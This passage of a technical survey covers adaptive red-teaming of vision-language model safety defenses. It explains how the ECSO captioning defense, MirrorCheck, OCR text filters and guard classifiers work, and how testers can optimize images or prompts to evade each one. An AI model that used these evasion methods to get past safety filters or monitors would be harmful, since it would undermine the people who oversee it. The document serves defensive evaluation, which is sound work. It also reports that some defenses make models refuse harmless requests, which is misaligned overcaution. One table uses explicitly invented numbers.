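AdaShield, a defense aimed at meaning, did much better in the same benchmark. It puts a safety prompt in front of the input, and it reduced FigStep's average success rate to under 1%. But the attack images were again static, and Nasr and colleagues' results for Spotlighting and RPO are a good reason to distrust a low success rate from static attacks when the defense consists of prompt text.

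### Red-teaming agents that write and draw

Automated attackers now combine text with images. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that chooses among 17 attack strategies for VLMs, combines them, and revises its attack using a judge's feedback for up to 30 turns. A memory stores the most successful attempt for each pairing of risk category and strategy. The agent mostly ignores this memory early on while it explores, then later reuses what worked. This is meant to keep the attacker from settling on a few templates, a common failure of automated red-teaming.

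On a set of harmful requests given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 95.2%. Choosing the best single strategy for each request with hindsight scored 84.0%, and the best earlier method scored 72.1%. So combining and revising strategies found attacks that trying each one separately missed. The agent's attacks were also more varied, with an average diversity of 0.42, measured with image and text embeddings, against 0.20 to 0.29 for three other methods. Some of the agent's advantage comes from having 30 turns, since several of the comparison methods make only one attempt.

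The most useful result for testing defenses comes from retraining. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an open VLM, InternVL3-38B, on an existing set of jailbreak examples. The success rate of a simple image-shuffling attack dropped from 67.7% to 20.6%, but ARMS still succeeded 98.0% of the time. Fine-tuning on ARMS's own successful attacks reduced the shuffling attack's success rate to zero and an automated text attacker's from 82.7% to 17.3%, but ARMS's fell only to 69.6%. The last model would have looked fairly safe if tested with only the two older attacks.

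ARMS attacked the models' own safety training, with no purifier or captioner in front, so its scores don't measure how well those components would resist attack. It could attack a defended system without changes, since it needs only the system's answers.

### Budgets, judges and the claim under test

Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a large computing budget, arguing that a defense isn't secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of GPUs. Real attackers may have less, but the budget mattered little for the text defenses. Across the models and defenses that search was run on, the median number of queries to a first success ranged from 13 to 110, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. A service might notice dozens of odd requests from one account, but someone planning a prompt injection can develop it privately on a copy of a public defense and send the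 victim only the finished version.

Newer models better resist attackers with small budgets. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran language-model attackers against systems including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the attacker's first turn counted and 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 adaptive rounds. These rates are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, though the scenarios differ and 15 rounds is a short search. Total success rates were similar for Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but on one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. Pooling three attackers uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of the attacks that work.

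The judge is a more serious problem, because an attacker that optimizes a judge's score will exploit the judge's flaws. When Nasr and colleagues let the reinforcement-learning attacker choose both the target phrase and the surrounding text against StruQ, it learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the higher score was not evidence about the defense. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand. ARMS also gives its agent feedback from a judge, but it doesn't describe a manual check of every success. Its headline figure on the harmful requests is an average judge score, not a share of successful attempts. Replacing the judge in one of its other evaluations raised the success rate from 76.9% to 100%.

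Semantic attacks are especially hard to judge because the harmful words are already in the image. MMJ-Bench scored FigStep on InstructBLIP at 54% with GPT-4 as judge and at 14% with the HarmBench classifier. InstructBLIP often just repeated the text in the image, which GPT-4 tended to count as harmful and the classifier didn't. A tester can reduce this problem by reporting scores from two judges and reading a sample of the answers, including some that both judges scored the same way.

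Whether such attacks refute a defense's original claim depends on the claim. The claims for Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign set no limit on how an injection may be worded, so any text that works counts against them. DiffPure's main claim covered only perturbations of up to 8/255, so a picture of printed words can't refute it. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) argues that small perturbation bounds no longer apply to attacks on these models. That is plainly true of jailbreaks, where the attacker uploads the image and has nobody to hide the changes from. It is less clear for prompt injection, since a user might notice strange writing in a photo. Even if DiffPure's claim had held up, a VLM developer would therefore still lack protection against the attacks that matter most.

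Zhao and colleagues made a different kind of claim for BlueSuffix, assuming that attackers design their prompts independently of the defense. An attack built with knowledge of BlueSuffix wouldn't contradict their claim, but results for MELON suggest that keeping a defense's design secret offers little protection. Hiding MELON's design from the attacker lowered the attack success rate on Llama only from 95% to 76%.

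## ECSO: replacing the image with a caption

A diffusion purifier removes fine noise but mostly preserves a picture's meaning, so it offers little protection against a harmful request printed in large letters. ECSO, introduced in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), converts suspicious images to text instead. The method is based on two observations about VLMs.

One observation behind ECSO is that adding an image weakens a model's safety training. The ECSO paper tested this with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless image that isn't needed to answer it. Four of the five VLMs tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the images, but all five did so almost every time without them.

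The other is that VLMs are good at recognizing harmful answers. The five models correctly classified between 86.9% and 96.6% of 1,000 answers written by LLaVA, half of them harmful. This was a fairly easy test because the harmless half came from ordinary questions, so few answers were borderline. Even a model with 95% accuracy could miss 10% of the harmful answers if all its mistakes fell on that half.

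### The four steps

1. The VLM answers the request with the image, as usual.
2. The same VLM receives the image, the request and its own answer, and replies "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the answer is harmful. If it replies "no", the user gets the first answer.
3. If it replies "yes", the VLM writes a caption. The prompt includes the user's request, so that the caption covers what the request asks about.
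4. The VLM answers again from the request and the caption, without the image. The prompt tells it to answer in a harmless and ethical way.

Fitting the caption to the question matters when step 2 raises a false alarm. In one example, a user asked about two elephants. The model answered correctly from a caption written for that question, which gave the animals' positions, and incorrectly from a general caption that left out the positions. On three benchmarks of ordinary questions, no model had a false alarm rate above 4.6%, and ECSO barely changed the models' scores.

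### Reported results

The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers. The first three rows come from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harmful content is in the image.

| Where the harmful content is | No defense | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| A picture generated from harmful keywords | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| The keywords printed as text | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| A generated picture with the keywords printed below it | 48.8% | 86.4% |
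| The typed request (VLSafe) | 20.5% | 91.8% |

Gou and colleagues print 31.7% and 32.1% as the undefended averages for the second and third rows, but their figures for the individual categories average 48.1% and 48.8%. The table uses the recalculated averages because they also match the gains the paper reports.

The ECSO paper left out the benchmark's other five categories, which cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, because the models did badly on them even without images. ECSO can only restore safety behavior the language model already has, and with it LLaVA's harmless rate on these categories rose only from 2.2% to 2.5% for pictures with printed keywords.

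All of these attacks were static. Gou and colleagues also show one example each of other attacks, including an image that an earlier study had optimized to make MiniGPT-4 produce hate speech. The caption of that image was hateful, but the model refused when it received the caption without the image. This shows that an image can control the caption, though nobody had optimized this one to bypass ECSO.

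### Where the gradient stops

ECSO blocks the gradient at two points, the yes/no judgment and the caption. A small change to a pixel alters the token probabilities at both points but usually doesn't change the chosen words.

The captioner's output probabilities still have gradients, as in the EOT objective for text output, so a tester can compute how each pixel affects the probability of the captioner writing any given text. The tester can do the same for the probability of "no" in step 2, because Gou and colleagues give the model the image in that step by default. The tester holds the wording of the first answer fixed while computing that gradient, then generates a new first answer after each update to the image.

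In step 4, the image can affect the answer only through the caption, so a tester can study this step without an image by typing captions directly into the last prompt. No image can do better on this route than the best caption the captioner could write. If a thorough search finds no caption that produces the unwanted answer, an image attack has no known caption to target, although a better search might still find one.

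### Testing through the captioner

A tester can try these methods on harmless content, such as a photo of a dog on a beach with the target caption "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall". Because nothing here is harmful, the self-judgment would be "no" and ECSO would never generate a caption, so the tester has to fix the judgment at "yes" for the test.

In the most direct method, the tester uses PGD to minimize the negative log-probability of the target caption, which is the loss in the EOT objective without the random masks. How far the loss has to fall depends on how the captioner picks its tokens. Gou and colleagues turned off random sampling, so most of their models always write the most probable token. If the attack raises each of ten target tokens to a probability of 0.6, one of these models writes the target every time, while a captioner that samples writes it exactly only 0.6%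 of the time.

The loss on the caption requires the tester to know which caption leads to the desired answer. A relaxed caption avoids this by connecting the final answer to the image. In place of one chosen word, the tester passes on a weighted mixture of word embeddings:

$$\tilde e_i = \sum_{w}\pi_i(w)\,E(w),\qquad \pi_i(w)=\frac{p_i(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w'}p_i(w')^{1/T}}$$

$E(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$, $p_i(w)$ is its probability at position $i$, and $T$ is a temperature. Suppose the captioner gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "wolf" 0.4. At $T=1$, the mixture is 60% dog and 40% wolf, which is unlike any real caption. At $T=0.1$, it is about 98% dog. At $T=0.01$, it is almost entirely dog, but its gradient is practically zero, so the original problem returns. A common variant, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the log-probabilities to imitate sampling.

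The tester can use the real caption in the forward pass and the mixture only to compute the gradient, which is a form of BPDA. The loss can be the probability of a target answer such as "The bicycle is red." In either case, only the answer to the real caption counts toward the final score. A tester who cannot compute gradients can search over changes to the image or the request and score each one on the final answer, as in the attacks on the twelve language-model defenses.

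### Two ways the defense can fail

ECSO fails if the self-judgment never triggers, because the user then gets the first answer, which the VLM wrote with the image in place. It also fails if the judgment triggers but the caption carries the harmful request into the text-only pass and the model complies. The attack success rate is the sum of the two:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr(\text{harmful first answer, judgment "no"}) + \Pr(\text{judgment "yes", harmful second answer})$$

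Suppose an attack gets a harmful first answer on 80 of 100 requests. The model flags 76 of these, and the second answer is harmful for 4 of the 76. Together with the 4 unflagged answers, that gives an ASR of 8%, about the same as ECSO's 8.2% on VLSafe. If a new attack gets the model to flag only 40 of the 80, and about 5% of the second answers are still harmful, the ASR rises to 42%. An attack that doesn't change the judgment but makes half of the second answers harmful also reaches 42%. An evaluator can't tell from the ASR alone which step failed, so they should record the judgment and both answers for every attempt.

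Each failure needs a different attack. To evade the judgment, the tester combines the loss for the desired first answer with $-\log p(\text{"no"})$ from step 2. In a harmless version, the tester could replace the judging question with "Does the answer mention an animal?" and search for an image whose first answer names the dog while the judgment is still "no". To attack the second pass, the tester fixes the judgment at "yes" and uses the caption losses above. The end-to-end test must then use the real judgment, because an image optimized for its caption may lose its effect on the first answer.

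### An unrelated image that switches the defense on

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan et al., August 2026) tested ECSO on newer models. Its attacks encode a harmful request as a programming exercise or a formal logic problem, which can get past safety training that works on plainly worded requests. The requests are typed text, and the defender attaches an unrelated "decoy" image to each one.

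Against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the programming attack succeeded 83% of the time both with no defense and with ECSO. Attaching a decoy picture of a sentence about a mountain landscape cut the attack's success rate under ECSO to 10%, and a blank white image cut it to 14%. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that ECSO treats inputs with images differently. Their description of their implementation largely confirms this, since their version skips the self-judgment when there is no image, and adding any image turns the defense on.

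They then tested two adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini, with 50 requests per condition. In one, the attacker replaced the decoy with an image containing text that told the model to comply, so that the caption would repeat the instruction. In the other, the attacker added typed text asking the model to begin its answer harmlessly, to mislead the self-judgment.

| Condition | Programming attack | Formal-logic attack |
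|---|---|---|
| No defense | 78% | 62% |
| ECSO with a decoy image | 6% | 10% |
| Attacker's image in place of the decoy | 24% | 12% |
| Typed text aimed at the judgment | 8% | 0% |
| Both adaptive attacks | 2% | 0% |

The strongest adaptive attack raised the programming attack's success rate from 6% to 24%, still far below the 78% measured without the defense. With 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% is about 14% to 37%. Combining the attacks backfired because the insistent wording led the model to refuse 46 of 50 requests.

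Zhang and colleagues warn that 24% overstates the attack's success. They read the 12 successful answers and found that most were code scaffolds without working harmful content. Their judge tends to count such scaffolds as successes, which probably inflates the undefended 78% too. When they had three other judges score stored answers to the programming attack, the rates differed by a factor of two to four. For GPT-4o mini with ECSO and no decoy, one judge gave 17% where the original gave 68%. The decoy helped under every judge, so the direction of its effect is better established than any single percentage.

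Zhang and colleagues describe the adaptive test as evidence that the defense is "not trivially bypassed", but "not evidence of robustness", because it covers one model and two attacks on one route. Both attacks were also fixed, with no optimization against the system's responses. They did not test an attacker who puts the encoded request inside the attached image.

The 6% may also overstate how well the defense would work in practice. In the study's worked example, the judging prompt and the final prompt contain the original request in plain words, though the attacker sent only the encoded version. A deployed system would have only the encoded text, which is harder to judge. Parts of the example are reconstructed from templates, so the actual runs may not have used the plain request.

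The decoy also makes models refuse harmless requests. Without ECSO, attaching it raised the refusal rate from 4% to 20% on GPT-4o mini and from 22% to 79% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues avoided these refusals by attaching the image only when a small model classified the input as encoded. That classifier caught nearly all the programming attacks but only 12% to 16% of the formal-logic ones.

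### MirrorCheck: redrawing the image

MirrorCheck also depends on a caption, but uses it to detect perturbed images. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, start from the fact that an attack on a captioner makes the caption wrong. Their system has the VLM describe the image, gives the description to a text-to-image model, and compares the redrawn image with the original. If $I$ is an image encoder and $G$ the text-to-image model, the system flags an input $x$ with caption $t$ when

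$$\cos\big(I(x),\,I(G(t))\big) < \tau$$

If an attack makes the VLM describe the beach photo as a red bicycle, the redrawn image shows a bicycle and the similarity drops. With BLIP-2 as the captioner, the average similarity in one setting was 0.73 for clean images and 0.50 for attacked ones. A randomized version picks the text-to-image model and several encoders at random for each input and adds small random noise to the encoders' weights.

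The randomized version classified at best 99% of clean and attacked images correctly. On MiniGPT-4, its accuracy was only 67%, compared with 85% for adapted versions of CIDER and JailGuard. Clean images scored only slightly higher than attacked ones there, which suggests that the check needs a captioner that describes ordinary images well.

MirrorCheck and ECSO cover different attacks. A harmful request printed in a picture can get an accurate caption, which gives MirrorCheck no mismatch to detect. ECSO checks answers for harm, not accuracy, so it would let through a false but harmless caption.

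Fares and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on their own defense, MirrorCheck. They trained a small adapter network on 34,000 pairs to translate the captioner's internal representation into the text representation that the image generator uses. The attack used the real caption in the forward pass, sent the gradient back through the adapter, and averaged over the defense's random choices. Its loss favored both the attacker's target caption and a high similarity between the original and redrawn images. With at least seven encoders, MirrorCheck still detected more than 98% of cases.

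That result comes from ten pairs of images and targets. A detector that catches all ten attacks could still have a true evasion rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In an appendix, the defense does much worse against a second adaptive attack with a different loss. When the attacker knew all the encoders, detection accuracy was between 50% and 85%, depending on the number of encoders and whether their weights had random noise. If half the images were clean, as in the main experiments, 50% is no better than guessing. Every figure is a multiple of five points, which suggests a test of about 20 images.

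A robustness claim should rest on the lowest accuracy under a valid attack, although Fares and colleagues call these results high. They found that the adaptive attacks produced captions less like the target, so evading the detector seems to reduce the attacker's control. They report detection and caption similarity separately, but a full test would count the images that both pass the detector and produce the target caption.

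### Attacks that these studies did not run

None of the three studies optimized an image through ECSO to change either the probability of "no" or the caption. Gou and colleagues used existing attacks, and Zhang and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on GPT-4o mini, a commercial model whose gradients outsiders can't compute. ECSO also runs on open models, including three on which Zhang and colleagues repeated the decoy experiment, so a white-box test is possible with ordinary tools.

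The studies also leave it unclear how much ECSO helps current models when the request is in the image. The method relies on models being less safe with images than without them, but Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in some newer models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with no defense, requests encoded as set theory succeeded 54% of the time as typed text and 34% as pictures of the same text. Where a model is already safer with an image, removing the image in step 4 could make the second answer less safe than the first. The easiest way to find out is to run each request through step 4 with the judgment fixed at "yes" and compare the results with those from the undefended model.

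## Filters that read text in images with OCR

ECSO replaces a suspicious image with a caption. An optical character recognition (OCR) filter is simpler. It extracts the words from an image, checks them with a keyword list or a text classifier, and passes the original image to the model if the words look acceptable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company ran images through an OCR tool and computed moderation scores on the extracted text to stop users from evading its text filters by putting a request in an image.

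The system card reports a 100% refusal rate on screenshots of requests that the model should refuse. This result reflects both the filters and the model's own safety training, so it doesn't show how much the OCR step contributed. The test was also static, because the screenshots showed text from an existing dataset.

### From pixels to a decision

An OCR engine typically works in three stages. In the detection stage, a neural network scores each part of the image for how likely it is to contain text. The software keeps the parts above a threshold, joins neighboring ones into boxes and crops the image to each box. In the recognition stage, a second network divides each crop into narrow vertical strips and gives every strip a probability for each character in its alphabet and for a "blank" symbol. The decoding stage turns these probabilities into a string.

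Many engines decode with a rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, both "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" become "cat". The probability of a string $s$ is the sum over all the strip sequences π that reduce to it:

$$P(s)=\sum_{\pi:\,B(\pi)=s}\ \prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t)$$

$B$ is the merge-and-delete rule, and $p_t(\pi_t)$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_t$ at strip $t$. A simple decoder skips the sum and takes the most probable symbol in each strip.

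| Step | Hard decision | Why the gradient stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Keep or drop a region | A region just under the threshold has no effect on anything later |
| Decoding | Choose one character per strip | The string stays the same until one character replaces another |
| Confidence check, in some engines | Discard uncertain readings | The reading either counts in full or disappears |
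| Judgment | Allow or block | The output changes only at a match or a threshold |

The scores just before each decision have gradients, so a tester with an open OCR engine can use the detection scores and $P(s)$ as differentiable stand-ins, as in BPDA. A tester can often find gaps in the filter without gradients, by rendering the same word in many ways and checking which versions the engine reads. A failed gradient attack is therefore very weak evidence that an OCR filter is robust.

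A keyword list adds another weakness, since one wrong character can prevent a match. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) measured errors on scans of old Greek editions. The better of two traditional OCR engines got a median of 4.1% of characters wrong, but 11.7% of words. Clean modern print is much easier to read, but the gap between the two rates shows why exact matching is fragile. A list that tolerates one wrong letter would catch more misread words, but it would also match "gum" and "sun" to "gun".

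### Two readers of one image

The more serious weakness is that the filter and the protected model read the image separately. The filter checks only the OCR engine's transcript, so text that the engine misses but the model can read gets through. *FigStep* reported an early sign of this problem in 2023, when a separate OCR check did not stop its attack.

Karamolegkou and colleagues show that VLMs and traditional OCR engines fail differently. LightOnOCR-1B, a VLM built for transcription, matched the better engine's 4.1% character error rate on the Greek scans but got 17.8% of words wrong. When the researchers scrambled characters in rendered text, the error rates of five VLMs rose by 11 to 42 percentage points across Greek and Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 points for the traditional engines. One likely reason is that VLMs tend to replace odd text with something more plausible, although unfamiliar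 character sequences may also be harder for them to read.

A transcript can also lose information even when every word is correct. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), models given external OCR transcripts of text in images still did worse than with the original text. This suggests that layout carries some of the meaning. For example, a filter that receives only a list of the words in a diagram has no information about which ones the arrows connect.

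### The marker-word test

A tester can measure the mismatch between the OCR engine and the model without harmful content by rendering random, ordinary words such as "walnut" or "lantern" in varied styles. The words should be random so that the model cannot guess them from context. Both the OCR engine and the model process every image, with the same settings as in the deployed system.

The text styles in the test should cover the conditions the system will meet. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, varied font size, rotation, blur and contrast, and found that the same change affected different models very differently. They measured how often the models followed instructions in images, not how accurately they read the text, but the differences are a good reason to repeat the test for each model.

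Whether people can read altered text in an image is a poor guide to whether a model can. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that VLMs with near-perfect accuracy on clean text did much worse on altered text that people still read easily.

The table below shows **invented numbers** for 1,000 images.

| Style | Images | Both read the word | Only OCR reads it | Only the model reads it | Neither reads it |
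|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain print | 400 | 392 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Low contrast | 300 | 230 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Rotated | 200 | 160 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Handwriting | 100 | 30 | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 812 | 60 | 70 | 58 |

Where both read the word, the filter can judge the text that the model acts on. Where only OCR reads it, the filter may raise a false alarm, but the text cannot instruct the model. Where neither reads it, there is no immediate danger, though a better model could change that. The dangerous outcome is the one in which only the model reads the word, and the useful figure is its share of everything the model reads:

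$$\text{gap}=\frac{n_{\text{model only}}}{n_{\text{both}}+n_{\text{model only}}}$$

In this example, OCR misses 70 of the 882 words the model reads (7.9%). Comparing only their overall rates, 87.2% for OCR and 88.2% for the model, would understate this gap. The gap is 62.5% for handwriting (50 of 80 words) and 0.5% for plain print. An attacker can choose the style, so the worst style matters more than the average. The handwriting figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

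Asking a model to transcribe an image can understate how much of the text it reads. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, found that LLaVA could not write out the words in a typographic image. But when they matched the model's internal representation of each image patch to the nearest word in its vocabulary, the matches included "method", "illegal" and "organ", which reflected the image's content. They give only individual examples, so it is unclear how common the effect is. Another model, Llama 3.2 Vision, consistently refused to transcribe text, which does not show that it was unable to read it.

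The tester should record refusals separately and add a question whose answer depends on the word in the image, such as which of ten categories the named object belongs to. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The tester can also use images without text to measure how often each system reports a word that isn't there.

With a fixed set of styles, this is still a static test. To make it adaptive, the tester can add the marker words to a copy of the filter's blocklist and search for renderings that the filter allows and the model reads, using earlier results to choose new ones. This tests the complete system with harmless words. Finding no gap would not rule one out. If the filter missed 3% of the words that the model reads in some style, a sample of 100 such words would show no misses about 5% of the time.

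### Testing one reader at a time

In *DIVA*, Song, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran EasyOCR, an open-source OCR engine, on images with an overlaid keyword ("beat", "steal", "spy", "overdose" or "gun"). EasyOCR found the keyword in every image, and adding an adversarial perturbation did not change its output.

This is a static result because the researchers designed the overlay for a VLM to read, did not try to hide it from OCR, and included no term for the OCR engine in the perturbation's loss. The 100% therefore shows that EasyOCR reads plainly printed words, but not that it would find words an attacker had rendered to avoid it.

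Song, Tang and colleagues do not consider keyword matching a practical defense because the same words appear in many harmless images, such as a recipe that says to beat two eggs or an advertisement that calls a coat a steal. They argue that a useful filter would have to consider the extracted text together with the image and the prompt.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested the model half in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*. They made 300 images, each with two harmless phrases in the same place, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people and six recent commercial models, two each from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, transcribed the images at two sizes. The table shows how often they transcribed the whole phrase exactly.

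| Reader | Image size in pixels | Outlined phrase | Shaded phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 512 × 512 | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Six models | 512 × 512 | 80.3% to 99.7% | 0% to 1.0% |
| People | 64 × 64 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Six models | 64 × 64 | 0% | 93.7% to 100% |

At the larger size, the models read the outlined phrase and almost never the shaded one. Shrinking the image removed the outlines, and the models then read the shaded phrase nearly every time. The larger image also contained the shading, so the models probably missed the shaded phrase there because they prioritized sharp edges.

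A prompt explaining that there were two phrases and how to read each did not help. With this prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.99 phrases per large image but never got the shaded one right. Most of the models' wrong answers were unrelated to the real phrase. A filter that tells a VLM to look for hidden text may therefore get invented text and block harmless images because of it.

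İncidelen and colleagues tested only English text in one style of lettering and two sizes, and they did not test an OCR engine or a filter. Their results still matter for filters because systems often resize images before the model receives them, and the legible text can change with the size. The filter and the marker-word test should therefore both use the image as resized for the model.

### Replies to the mismatch

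The most direct response is to have the protected model transcribe the image itself. Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* that lower image quality can weaken a VLM's safety behavior even when the model still reads the text. They prompted the model to transcribe the text, assess its safety and only then answer, and they report that this reduced the problem without harming ordinary transcription. *Blind, Not Weak* also has the VLM transcribe first, but uses a separate guard to judge the text's safety.

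Even when the same model transcribes an image and answers questions about it, the transcript may omit text that affects the answer, since a transcription prompt and a user's question may draw on different parts of the image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compares two ways to arrange these steps, although it measures performance on ordinary tasks, not safety. The model either transcribes the image and solves the task in one pass, or transcribes it in a first pass and receives only the transcript in a second. Two passes remove the mismatch because text missing from the transcript can't affect the answer. However, the model also loses everything else in the picture, so this arrangement suits only images that consist mostly of text.

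Some models also transcribe too poorly for this approach. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, Aya-Vision-8B and Llama 4 Scout had character error rates above 200%. The rate can exceed 100% because invented characters count as errors. An attacker might optimize an image to control the transcript, as with ECSO's captions, but none of these studies reports testing this.

A filter can also combine several readers and block an image if any reader's transcript contains a forbidden request. Karamolegkou and colleagues provide indirect support by showing that traditional engines and VLMs make different errors, but they did not test a combination as a defense. The benefit depends on how much the errors overlap. In the invented example, OCR misses 50 of the 80 handwritten words that the model reads. If a second reader misses 40 of the 80, the number of words both miss could be anywhere from 10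 to 40, and would be about 25 if their errors were independent. Each reader also adds false alarms, so the marker-word test should score the combination as a whole.

A third response is to judge the image and the prompt together, which helps when neither is harmful alone. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) uses one model to read the text in the image and another to describe altered versions of the image. The text, the descriptions and the user's request are then combined in a prompt, with an instruction for the protected model to refuse if the combination could lead to harm. The reported attack success rate for MiniGPT-4 on MM-SafetyBench is below 1.70%.

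That benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, so the result doesn't measure robustness to adaptive ones. DefenSee also reads the text with BLIP-2, a different model from the ones it protects, so the mismatch between the filter and those models remains. To save time, it skips the whole check when an input closely resembles a stored harmless example and doesn't closely resemble a harmful one. An adaptive test should include inputs near that boundary. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a less favorable result for guard models that check images and text. They lowered an attack's average success by only 3 to 9 points, from a range of 48% to 58% without them.

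Checking the model's output avoids the problem of reading text in images, because the check looks at the answer itself, however the request arrived. The ECSO experiments offer some support, since VLMs judged answers well, though on a fairly easy test. OpenAI also applied its moderation classifiers to GPT-4V's text outputs, but the system card gives no figures for how often they caught an answer to a request hidden in an image. A tester can extend the marker-word test by adding a harmless topic, such as walnuts, to the output check's list of forbidden topics, then counting the answers about walnuts that get past both the OCR filter and the output check.

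## Separate guard models at the input and output

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges unsafe. Before language models had guards, researchers similarly added detectors to image classifiers to reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them with attacks that targeted the detector and classifier together. Testers can use the same method on a guard model by optimizing the score behind its allow-or-block decision.

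### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

Carlini and Wagner first tested ten detectors with a strong attack that made no attempt to evade them. Six did much worse than their designers had believed. One detector, which read the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of the examples made by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% while also flagging 28% of ordinary images.

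An attacker who knows the detector needs one image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". The merged classifier $G$ keeps the raw scores $Z_F(x)_i$ of the $N$ original classes unchanged. The score of the extra class depends on the detector's raw score $Z_D(x)$, which is positive when the detector rejects an image:

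$$G(x)_{N+1}=\big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{1\le k\le N} Z_F(x)_k$$

Suppose the highest ordinary class score is 5. If the detector's score is 0.4, the extra class gets 1.4 × 5 = 7, which is the highest score, so the merged classifier rejects the image. If the detector's score is −0.2, the extra class gets 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the classifier returns the ordinary label. The construction works only if the highest ordinary class score is positive.

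The attack then treats $G$ as an ordinary classifier and looks for a nearby image $x'$ with a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}G(x')_i-G(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second is positive while any other class, including "adversarial", outscores $t$, and κ sets how large a lead the attack aims for. The constant $c$ balances the terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its correct label, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by binary search. Against one detector, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image, and the average perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.31 in Euclidean length.

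No value of $c$ works well if one term varies by several orders of magnitude during the attack. Probabilities vary this much, so Carlini and Wagner used raw scores. The choice made a large difference in their attack on a detector based on dropout, which switches off neurons at random. The detector flags images whose predictions vary between random runs. Carlini and Wagner first put its uncertainty measure, which is computed from probabilities, into the merged classifier. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks, which made it look fairly strong. They then averaged the raw-score loss over several random versions of the network, an early form of EOT, and 98% of the attacks succeeded.

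The dropout detector was still the only one that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken". On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a perturbation about five times larger than without the detector, though people could not notice it.

Another detector measures how typical an image's internal representation is. To attack it, they kept the two losses separate and added a penalty that falls to zero once the image looks as typical as the median training image. They worked in two stages, first fooling the classifier and then adjusting the result until the detector accepted it, so that each stage could have its own value of $c$.

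### The score behind a guard's verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to check prompts and answers against a list of risk categories. Guards of this type write their verdict as text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing the word, the model computes a raw score for each, and the difference between them gives a probability:

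$$s(x)=z_{\text{unsafe}}(x)-z_{\text{safe}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

Suppose a small change to an image lowers $s$ from 3.0 to 2.6. The probability of "unsafe" falls from 95% to 93%, and the guard blocks both versions. An outsider gets the same refusal twice, while a tester with the guard's weights can see that the change helped. If the guard takes images, the tester can also compute the gradient of $s$ with respect to every pixel.

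For a VLM with a guard on each side, the tester can combine these scores with the loss on a target answer $y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p(y\mid x+\delta)+\lambda_{\text{in}}\max\big(s_{\text{in}}(x+\delta)+m,\,0\big)+\lambda_{\text{out}}\max\big(s_{\text{out}}(x+\delta,y)+m,\,0\big)$$

Both guards block when $s$ is above zero, and $m$ is a small margin. Each penalty is zero once its guard's score is at or below $-m$, so the attack can then focus on the other terms. The tester starts with small weights λ and raises the weight of any guard that still blocks. If the VLM then stops producing the target, the weight is too high.

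If an output guard reads only the answer, its score for a fixed target answer $y$ doesn't depend on the image, so the tester can choose a $y$ that passes the guard before optimizing any pixels. If the guard also receives the image, its score has a gradient with respect to the image, like the input guard's. Either way, the VLM may write something other than $y$, so the final evaluation still has to run the complete system.

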